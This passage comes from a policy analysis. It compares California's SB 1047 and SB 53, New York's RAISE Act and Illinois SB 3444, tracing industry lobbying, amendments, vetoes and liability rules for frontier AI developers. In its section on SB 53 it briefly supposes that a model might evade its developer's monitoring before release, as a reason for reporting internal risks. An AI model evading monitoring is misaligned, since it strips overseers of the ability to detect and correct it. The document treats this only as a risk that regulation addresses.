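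The second premise overstates the bill. CalChamber wrote that developers would be liable for any potential harm from a model built on theirs, even if they had played no part in building it. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that the model would cause no harm. It also covered only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. The venture capital association, NVCA (2024), had a stronger case against an early version, which required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, but that clause was gone by August.

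Anthropic (2024) answered the first premise in its July letter. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to stop them. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look into how people might misuse it.

That works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well once somebody else can retrain the model, as the Assembly committee's staff recognised in June. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures showing that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. Yet under the bill the original developer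 stayed responsible until another company had retrained the model using nearly a third as much computing power as the threshold for a new model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of retraining.

The final text made this more confusing. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that both sides were arguing about. This looks like a drafting error. The developer would still have had to describe how its tests accounted for later modifications, so a court could have held it responsible for ignoring an obvious one.

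### Open-weight models

The misuse problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and alter. Developers cannot recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. If developers owe a duty of care for altered copies, their lawyers may tell them not to publish, which would hurt the start-ups and researchers who build on free models. Meta, whose Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times, had the most at stake among the large companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) shared the concern but wanted legislators to improve the bill.

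Andreessen Horowitz argued that the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it, and that Wiener was wrong to deny this. The June text supports the firm, because it exempted derivatives outside the developer's control but not original models. The final text also exempted original models outside the developer's control, so Meta would not have needed a shutdown switch for copies of Llama on other people's computers.

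The duty of care was harder to fix. If a developer found that its model could, without safeguards, guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could keep the weights private and argue that its safeguards made release reasonable. If it published the weights, others could remove the safeguards, so the bill might well have forbidden publication. Wiener was right that this did not amount to a ban on open source, since developers could still publish models without dangerous abilities, but opponents were also right that the bill would have treated the two kinds of release differently. Whether that is a defect depends on whether anyone should be free to publish such a dangerous model, which no amendment could have settled.

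Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. But by the measure he used, three of the top six models were already Chinese in August 2024, when no American developer faced such a law.

### Leaving California

Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all warned that the bill would drive AI work out of the state. The argument assumes that compliance would cost enough to matter and that a company could avoid the bill by moving. Wiener disputed the second assumption, saying that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. He also recalled that technology companies had wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law.

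Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text required no connection with California, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. The bill's definition of a developer does not require such a connection. Wiener's claim therefore depended on how courts would have applied the law to a company that trained its models in Texas and sold them in San Francisco, which is uncertain.

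Instead of relocating, a company could withhold its models from Californians, which was a more realistic threat. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules. But California was home to most of the leading AI companies and many of their customers, and none of the letters estimated what it would cost to give up those customers.

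### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic was the only large developer to negotiate in public. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote that the company did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, he wrote, the company "may or may not" support the bill.

Anthropic wanted to replace what it called pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Under the July text, the state could set standards for safety protocols and sue for large penalties when a company fell short of them, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but letting them decide its contents. A developer would share liability if its poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

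The table compares its main requests with the final text. Here, "repair" means a change that removes an ambiguity, or an irrelevant or unworkable rule, without lowering protection against catastrophe.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Dilution or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent danger | Largely accepted for penalties; court orders still available for any violation | Dilution |
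| Let the quality of the protocol count in judging reasonable care | Accepted | Repair |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took some of its powers | Dilution |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Accepted | Dilution |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Accepted; the attorney general could also see the full text | Repair |
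| Drop rules on uniform prices for models and computing | Accepted | Repair |
| Set a cost floor, of at least $10 million, for fine-tuning to create a new covered model | Accepted at $10 million | Some of each |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Rejected | Would have diluted |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Rejected | Would have diluted |
| Report incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours | Rejected | Would have diluted |
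| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected | Would have diluted |

The change in the first row matters most, and Anthropic had a serious reason to request it. Its policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product, so a state agency with no experience of building models might easily have locked in the wrong rules. The drawback is that penalties come late. Deterrence assumes that a company will fear a judgment, but a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and it may fail before paying. The change was dilution by the definition used here, though someone who expects regulators to choose badly could still think it justified.

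The change was smaller than some reports suggested. The attorney general kept the power to seek a court order, which Anthropic complained about, although Silicon Republic wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. Legislators also made parts of the bill stricter. The June version started audits in 2028 and the final version in 2026, although a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release.

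In its second letter, dated 21 August and signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) judged the bill to be about halfway between the original version and its own proposal. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still disliked the agency's power over audits and the short reporting deadline, among other things. Silicon Republic wrongly listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents a day later. Calling it a supporter would also be an overstatement, because Anthropic set out pros and cons for Newsom in the letter and never asked him to sign the bill.

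Anthropic stood to benefit from some parts of SB 1047 and to be constrained by others. It already had a protocol, so the duty to write one would have required little extra work from it while putting pressure on rivals that had none. The clauses it tried to remove or loosen, on outside control, reporting and whistleblowers, would have constrained Anthropic as much as any other company. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. That was harsher than its August letter, which had praised the final bill for letting companies decide the details of their protocols.

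According to Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024), Wiener said he had met the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Despite his concessions, OpenAI declared its opposition on the day of Anthropic's second letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce followed the next day. The day after that, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amount of clarification could fix the bill, and cited its members' voluntary commitments as a sign of good faith. The amendments may have helped to hold votes in the Assembly, but there is no record of which members would otherwise have voted no.

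### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024 and gave three reasons in his message (Newsom, 2024). First, he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by size and cost, though a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. Second, he objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Third, he said it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

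All three resembled arguments in the industry's letters. CalChamber had complained on 6 September that the bill equated size with risk and would leave dangers from cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. NetChoice had wanted the law to address uses instead of development. Meta and the trade associations had said the science was not ready.

Newsom rejected other arguments outright. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and so with NetChoice's claim that the harms were theoretical. He also disagreed with those who denied California a role in national security, which had been OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He did not mention open-source models or liability for other people's misuse, the subjects the industry had written about most. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies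 were based in the state, but he did not predict that companies would leave.

The overlap does not prove that the letters persuaded the governor, because he had already warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object" at a symposium in May. CalChamber quoted that remark when it asked him for the veto.

If small models can be just as dangerous, as he argued, a legislature could also respond by covering more of them, which CalChamber was not asking for. His objection to size did identify a real gap, because the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027 but could not have changed the $100 million floor. A dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the bill until legislators acted again.

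In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's computing threshold but not its duty of care or audits. This suggests that those duties had troubled him more than how SB 1047 selected models. Alternatively, he may have accepted the threshold after a group of experts reported. Senator Scott Wiener's office notes that Newsom convened the group after the veto to supply the evidence he said was missing.

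## Support for amended transparency laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. Anthropic stopped short of asking for SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it, which they did largely on the model of California's law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both changed so much before they were final that a company's support for either means little unless we know when it was given.

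### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025. They include the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, its review of safeguards before release, its protection of unreleased weights, its use of outside testers, and the risks from models it runs only internally. The law sets no standard for any of these, so a company could presumably meet the clause on outside testers by explaining that it uses none.

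When it releases a new frontier model, the company also publishes a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can include this information in a model card, which many developers already publish alongside their models. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish only a much shorter report of seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

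Some dangers could arise before a model is released, for instance if it evades its developer's monitoring. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

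### Why disclosure met less resistance

Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer careless even if it had followed its own plan. SB 53 removes that threat, a point Wiener stressed when he announced the disclosure duties in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. CalChamber and its allies opposed SB 53 too, but told him they greatly appreciated the change of approach.

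Potential penalties also shrank. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation of SB 1047, plus any damages. Under SB 53, the same developer risks $1 million per violation. For a company of that size, this is an ordinary business cost, but its lawyers cannot estimate its liability under an open-ended duty of care.

Most leading developers were already doing much of what the bill required. Anthropic noted this in its endorsement, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices.

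Unlike SB 1047, the bill also drew on the report of Newsom's experts. Before he signed it, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that this and the removal of SB 1047's most controversial provision made a veto harder to justify. CalChamber's coalition, which opposed the bill, also quoted the experts. It did not dispute their report but complained that SB 53 departed from it.

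Opposition in the state Senate hardly changed, however. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, against 30 to 9 for SB 1047. An earlier vote of 37 to 0, in May, came before Wiener added the disclosure duties, so it does not measure support for them. The positions that differed were those of the governor and the frontier developers, and no frontier developer was among the bill's registered opponents.

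### The letters of summer 2025

On 16 July an Assembly committee made the bill stricter by adding yearly independent audits, starting in 2030. It approved the bill 9 to 0 despite the industry's objections, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. No frontier developer was on the official list of supporters or opponents that day.

The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that was not in the version before the committee. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless amended. They warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers, likening this to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The bill already let developers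 redact whatever would endanger their cybersecurity, provided they gave a reason for each redaction. The coalition wanted developers to be allowed to redact other confidential information too, and the Chamber of Progress feared that the reasons themselves would reveal too much.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI. He did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto. OpenAI (2025) published the same request the next day.

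Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason for federal testing but a poor one for dropping California's requirements, since SB 53 does not require the state to test anything. Lehane's account of OpenAI's work with CAISI did not cover publishing a framework, reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers. The European code is more demanding, but he proposed that signing it should count as complying with California's rules, whether or not the company then followed the code. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything further.

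The enacted law contains a much narrower version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. A European code does not qualify. The July text had no such clause, so OpenAI's letter may have helped produce it, although trade associations and legislators had their own reasons to avoid duplicate reports.

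On 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025) urged the governor to oppose SB 53 and four other AI bills, which it called heavy-handed, and to veto them if they reached him unchanged. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) opposed SB 53 outright on 21 August, when the bill still included the audit duty.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments and five days before the Senate's final vote. It said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Its main argument was that, without a legal duty, competition might lead developers of increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law would stop them from gaining an advantage by doing so. The argument holds for disclosure, because the law prevents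 large developers from saving money or time by keeping their frameworks secret. It holds less well for safety itself, because a developer under pressure can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

Neither Meta nor Google appeared on the official lists of supporters and opponents in July or September. Senator Scott Wiener's office named both among the companies whose voluntary commitments SB 53 would turn into law, but companies that make such commitments may still not want a law enforcing them. The lists do not show whether either company lobbied in private or left the lobbying to its trade associations.

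### What legislators removed, and who had asked

Legislators weakened SB 53 twice, on 29 August and 5 September. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions, but did not say who had asked for what (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Wiener told the newspaper on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

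The letters fill part of this gap. The table compares the July text, including the committee's additions, with the enacted text and lists any public request for a change. "The coalition" refers to CalChamber's coalition.

| July 2025 | As enacted | Public request |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits every year from 2030 | Removed | None in the July letters, which address an earlier text |
| Attorney general may redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology advises; the legislature decides | The coalition objected to the attorney general's power |
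| Frontier plans "in specific detail" | A description of the company's approach | The coalition asked for more general disclosures |
| Report any theft of model weights | Report only if death or injury results | The coalition wanted fewer "vague triggers" but did not name this one |
| Report when a model first reaches a danger threshold | Removed | None in the July letters, which address an earlier text |
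| Whistleblower protection covers contractors | Certain employees only | The coalition objected to classing contractors as employees |
| Publish assessments of risk from internal use | Send confidential summaries to the state | The coalition asked for wider confidentiality |
| Revenue threshold of $100 million | $500 million for the heavier duties | OpenAI asked for relief for smaller developers; the coalition opposed thresholds based on a developer's size |

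When an amendment matches a group's request, we know that the group wanted the change but not whether it brought the change about. Legislators went further than the coalition had proposed by dropping contractors from the final text. The coalition's July letter had suggested a new category of "covered person" that would protect both employees and contractors.

The removal of the audit requirement is the hardest change to attribute. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill while it included the requirement, and some commenters on a draft of the report by Newsom's experts had called the auditing market immature. But neither the committee's list of amendments nor the account from Wiener's office names anyone as responsible for the removal. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough to check. The check for clarity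 mattered a good deal because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules. Nobody outside the company is now required to perform that check.

The enacted law lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it is potentially harsher on careless developers. Under the scale the committee set in July, an unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a developer could avoid a first such fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. In the enacted law, the $1 million maximum applies to every violation, with the amount depending on severity, and there is no period for correction. That is why the coalition was still complaining in September about a million-dollar fine for a paperwork error.

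The right to redact trade secrets was already in the July text, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* also counts it among the late concessions.

### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

As introduced, New York's bill was stricter than any version of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, required annual independent audits from the outset and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach 5% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for a later one.

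Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower section before both houses passed the bill in June, as the later print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows. They also replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum fine for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing and lowered it for those that had spent more. A company that had spent $2 billion would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation under the March text and up to $10 million under the June text.

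The June version also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. The March version required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required that those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and that better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

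Several accounts are unclear or wrong about this sequence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly notes that the final law lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, but a reader could easily conclude that Hochul had negotiated their removal. The California committee's staff, comparing the two states in September 2025, said the bill then on Hochul's desk included whistleblower protections, which had been removed months earlier.

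The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, according to Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Industry groups had failed to stop it in the legislature, and on 12 November Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that they were pressing Hochul to reject it. The article named the trade association NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, an industry group, among those that had lobbied against the bill. An industry-funded super PAC later campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly.

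### The agreement with Governor Hochul

On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to pass a second bill amending it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. She wrote in her memorandum that the June text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which repealed and replaced the whole June text.

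| | June 2025 text | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs; also models distilled from these at a cost above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Developers covered | Those that have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
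| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Publish a safety protocol; put appropriate safeguards in place; do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report; send the state summaries of internal risks |
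| Outside checking | No audit; state officials may see the almost unredacted protocol | No audit; a new state office receives reports and may write rules |
| Reporting time | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

(Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities.)

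The biggest loss of protection is the removal from the final law of the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The June text would have let the attorney general ask a court to block such a release, but the final law gives no express power to seek court orders. It punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company whose framework permits a reckless release can go ahead without violating the law.

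The reporting deadline stayed the same, but the definition of an incident narrowed, a second loss that the reporting row does not show. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the June text would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, by which time the warning is much less useful. New York took this definition from California, where legislators had narrowed it only months earlier.

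The final text also no longer covers distilled models, unless their own training passes the 10^26 threshold. CalChamber and others had long argued that laws based on size miss small but dangerous models, and the June text had addressed one such case by including distilled models. Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the law takes effect more than nine months later than under the June timetable.

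Other changes mainly bring New York into line with California. The "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework", and the transparency report has the same contents in both states. A developer that already publishes one for California has little extra to do, and New Yorkers could already read it online. The lower casualty threshold and the 24-hour deadline also came from SB 53, but they strengthen the Act by extending its reach.

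The switch from computing costs to revenue is harder to judge. The June text would have applied in full to a start-up that has spent $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year. Under the final text, the start-up must file incident reports and the less detailed version of the transparency report, but the main penalty clause, which covers only large frontier developers, does not apply to it. Anthropic had praised California for sparing smaller companies that are less likely to build powerful models. CalChamber's coalition thought the revenue test was a mistake, and Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But removing the $100 million cost floor keeps models under the Act even if they become cheap to train.

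The new office, in New York's Department of Financial Services, is also in dispute. Large developers fund the office, which can require additional reports and publications. No Californian agency has that power under SB 53. If the office uses it, New York's law could become stronger than California's without another vote. CalChamber's coalition had opposed giving California's attorney general a similar power, while Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. New York's final text also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California dropped.

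Hochul's complaint about specificity had some basis, because the June text did not define "appropriate safeguards" or "unreasonable risk", and a developer might have learned their meaning only in court. But legislators could have kept the duty and defined these terms more closely. Removing the duty changed the kind of law instead of clarifying it.

It is not clear how much of this the lobbyists caused. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The groups that wanted Hochul to reject the bill failed, but the law she enacted was weaker than the bill they had opposed. Newsom had already presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and if Hochul wanted consistent rules, she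 might have copied it without any lobbying. In that case, the industry influenced New York's law partly through California, where amendments in August and September 2025 had weakened SB 53 before Hochul used it as a model.

### Early support, bought support and late praise

No frontier developer is on the official record as supporting SB 53 early, when a company risked annoying its peers and could not be sure what the final text would say. The groups that sponsored the bill and backed the stricter July version were advocacy organisations, among them Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill later but before the final votes, when a veto was still possible and a frontier developer's backing could help a governor who had rejected the previous bill. No public evidence shows that the endorsement changed a vote or Newsom's mind.

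It is uncertain whether the amendments led to Anthropic's endorsement. The company joined the list of supporters between July and September, which is consistent with the cuts having won it over. SB 53 also resembled the bill Anthropic had asked for in 2024, in that companies write their own plans, incident reports are due in 15 days, and contractors get no whistleblower protection. Yet on 8 September Anthropic requested three improvements, and two of them, more detail about tests and regulators with the power to update rules, would have restored some of what legislators had just removed. It did not mention the audit. SB 53 also lacks the liability for a poor safety plan that Anthropic had proposed in 2024 as an alternative to enforcement before harm, so on that point the company endorsed a weaker bill than its own proposal.

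Amendments can fail to win support, as they did with CalChamber's coalition. In July the coalition told Wiener that it expected amendments could address its concerns. He accepted many of them, and in September the coalition thanked him, raised further objections and remained opposed unless he amended the bill again. The concessions may have softened its opposition or kept individual companies from joining in, but they did not produce a letter of support. A sponsor who gives up an audit clause without getting a written promise in return may gain nothing.

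Praising a law after it is signed is weak evidence of what a company wanted, because the outcome is already settled, and complying with it is even weaker evidence. On 19 December 2025, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). SB 53 was to take effect less than two weeks later.

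Companies that endorse a law late can still influence the next one. In August 2025, OpenAI wanted other agreements to substitute for California's rules. In 2026, it proposed a federal law that would adopt the state laws' requirements and override the state laws themselves. This suggests that OpenAI had come to accept the final duties, but it does not show that the company would have accepted the July version of SB 53 or the June version of the RAISE Act. The proposed federal law would also stop states from restoring provisions their legislators had cut.

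## Limits on liability for catastrophes

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fine developers for breaking their rules, but neither limits what victims might win in court under other laws. In February 2026, an Illinois state senator filed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst harms their models could cause, provided they published certain safety documents. OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

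### Damages as an incentive

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it. Legislators do not need to know which precautions work best, because the developer usually knows its models better than any official does and bears the cost of choosing badly. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability, which courts apply to some unusually dangerous activities, it pays even if it was careful.

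Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A $100 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $250 million of expected harm, so society should want the developer to buy it. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $10 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will not buy the safeguard unless the company is worth more than $200 billion.

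Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it causes, and this problem is probably worse for small developers than for the largest ones. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Anthropic was about to raise money in May 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. Its owners therefore have a great deal to lose.

Liability has other weaknesses as a catastrophe rule. Victims must prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is hard if the attackers also used textbooks and several other models. A judgment may come years after the executives who released the model have left the company. A severe enough catastrophe could also leave no one to bring a lawsuit or no one to answer it.

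These are better reasons to supplement liability, for example with compulsory insurance or duties that the state can enforce before anyone is hurt, than to remove it. The Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of US nuclear plant operators since 1957, but it also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool that compensates victims. SB 3444 included no insurance requirement or compensation fund.

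### What SB 3444 offered

The bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, applied to any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developing such a weapon therefore counted only if the resulting harm reached one of the thresholds, although Quartz (2026) listed it as a critical harm in itself.

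A cyberattack directed by a person would therefore have stayed under ordinary law, however much damage it did, and so would smaller disasters. For example, if a developer's carelessness had helped a terrorist kill or seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, the victims or their families could have sued. If there had been 100 victims, the developer could have claimed protection against all of those lawsuits.

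The judgment-proof problem also does little to justify the lower limit. The largest developers could pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter them effectively at that level, but the bill would have removed the threat there too.

To gain protection, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
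- It had published a transparency report at release, summarising the results of its tests and what it had done about the risks.
- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, among them testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. Like SB 53, the bill set no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could say that it would use no outside testers. The developer could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining why. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but protection depended on following the protocol before release, so a developer that later abandoned the monitoring might have kept its protection.

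A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified for immunity in Illinois more easily by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the European Union's code of practice, or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, Lehane had asked Newsom to accept much the same two substitutes for California's rules. Compliance with another state's similar law would also have counted, so a company that already obeyed SB 53 might have gained protection without doing anything new.

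The exception for recklessness was narrow because it covered only companies that knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The bill would still have protected a negligent company, which may simply have failed to look for risks. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that fault often does not matter in the law on highly dangerous activities, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove.

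The whole Act, including the shield, would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February and presented it on 9 April to the subcommittee he chaired. Cutinello (2026) described it as an initiative of OpenAI in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. At the same hearing, senators discussed bills that would have widened liability, including one that defined AI as a product. The trade association SIIA opposed that approach, saying that liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment". If courts agreed, some developers might not need a law to limit their liability.

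WIRED first reported OpenAI's support for the bill. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the company argued in its testimony against a patchwork of state rules. Munis reports that a spokesperson told WIRED the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic announced its opposition the following week. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with US state and local governments, told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since the bill covered only certain very large harms and excluded reckless developers. But Anthropic published a safety framework and had a federal testing agreement, so it could probably have used the protection it opposed. Munis presents the dispute as part of a continuing feud between the two companies, and rivalry may have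 made Anthropic more inclined to oppose the bill.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the day before Cunningham's bill. The table compares the two bills, using the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3261.

| | SB 3444 (OpenAI) | SB 3261 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Optional, in return for protection | Compulsory for large developers |
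| Standard for the plan | None | Must prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out |
| Releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | No rule | Forbidden |
| Outside checking | None required | Independent audit every year |
| Penalties | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers |
| Victims' lawsuits | Barred for critical harms if the developer meets the conditions | Unchanged |

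SB 3261 also required large chatbot providers to plan for risks to children and report incidents. Munis wrote that it would make developers liable when a model harmed a child, but the bill gave victims no new right to sue, and only the attorney general could seek its penalties. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counted as catastrophic under the bill, so ordinary lawsuits would still have provided most of the financial incentive.

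The ban on unreasonable risk resembled SB 1047's duty of care, and the attorney general could have enforced the ban before any harm occurred. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to restrict enforcement before harm, but by April 2026 the company was supporting a bill that allowed it.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had represented the company on the bill, told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer, she said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

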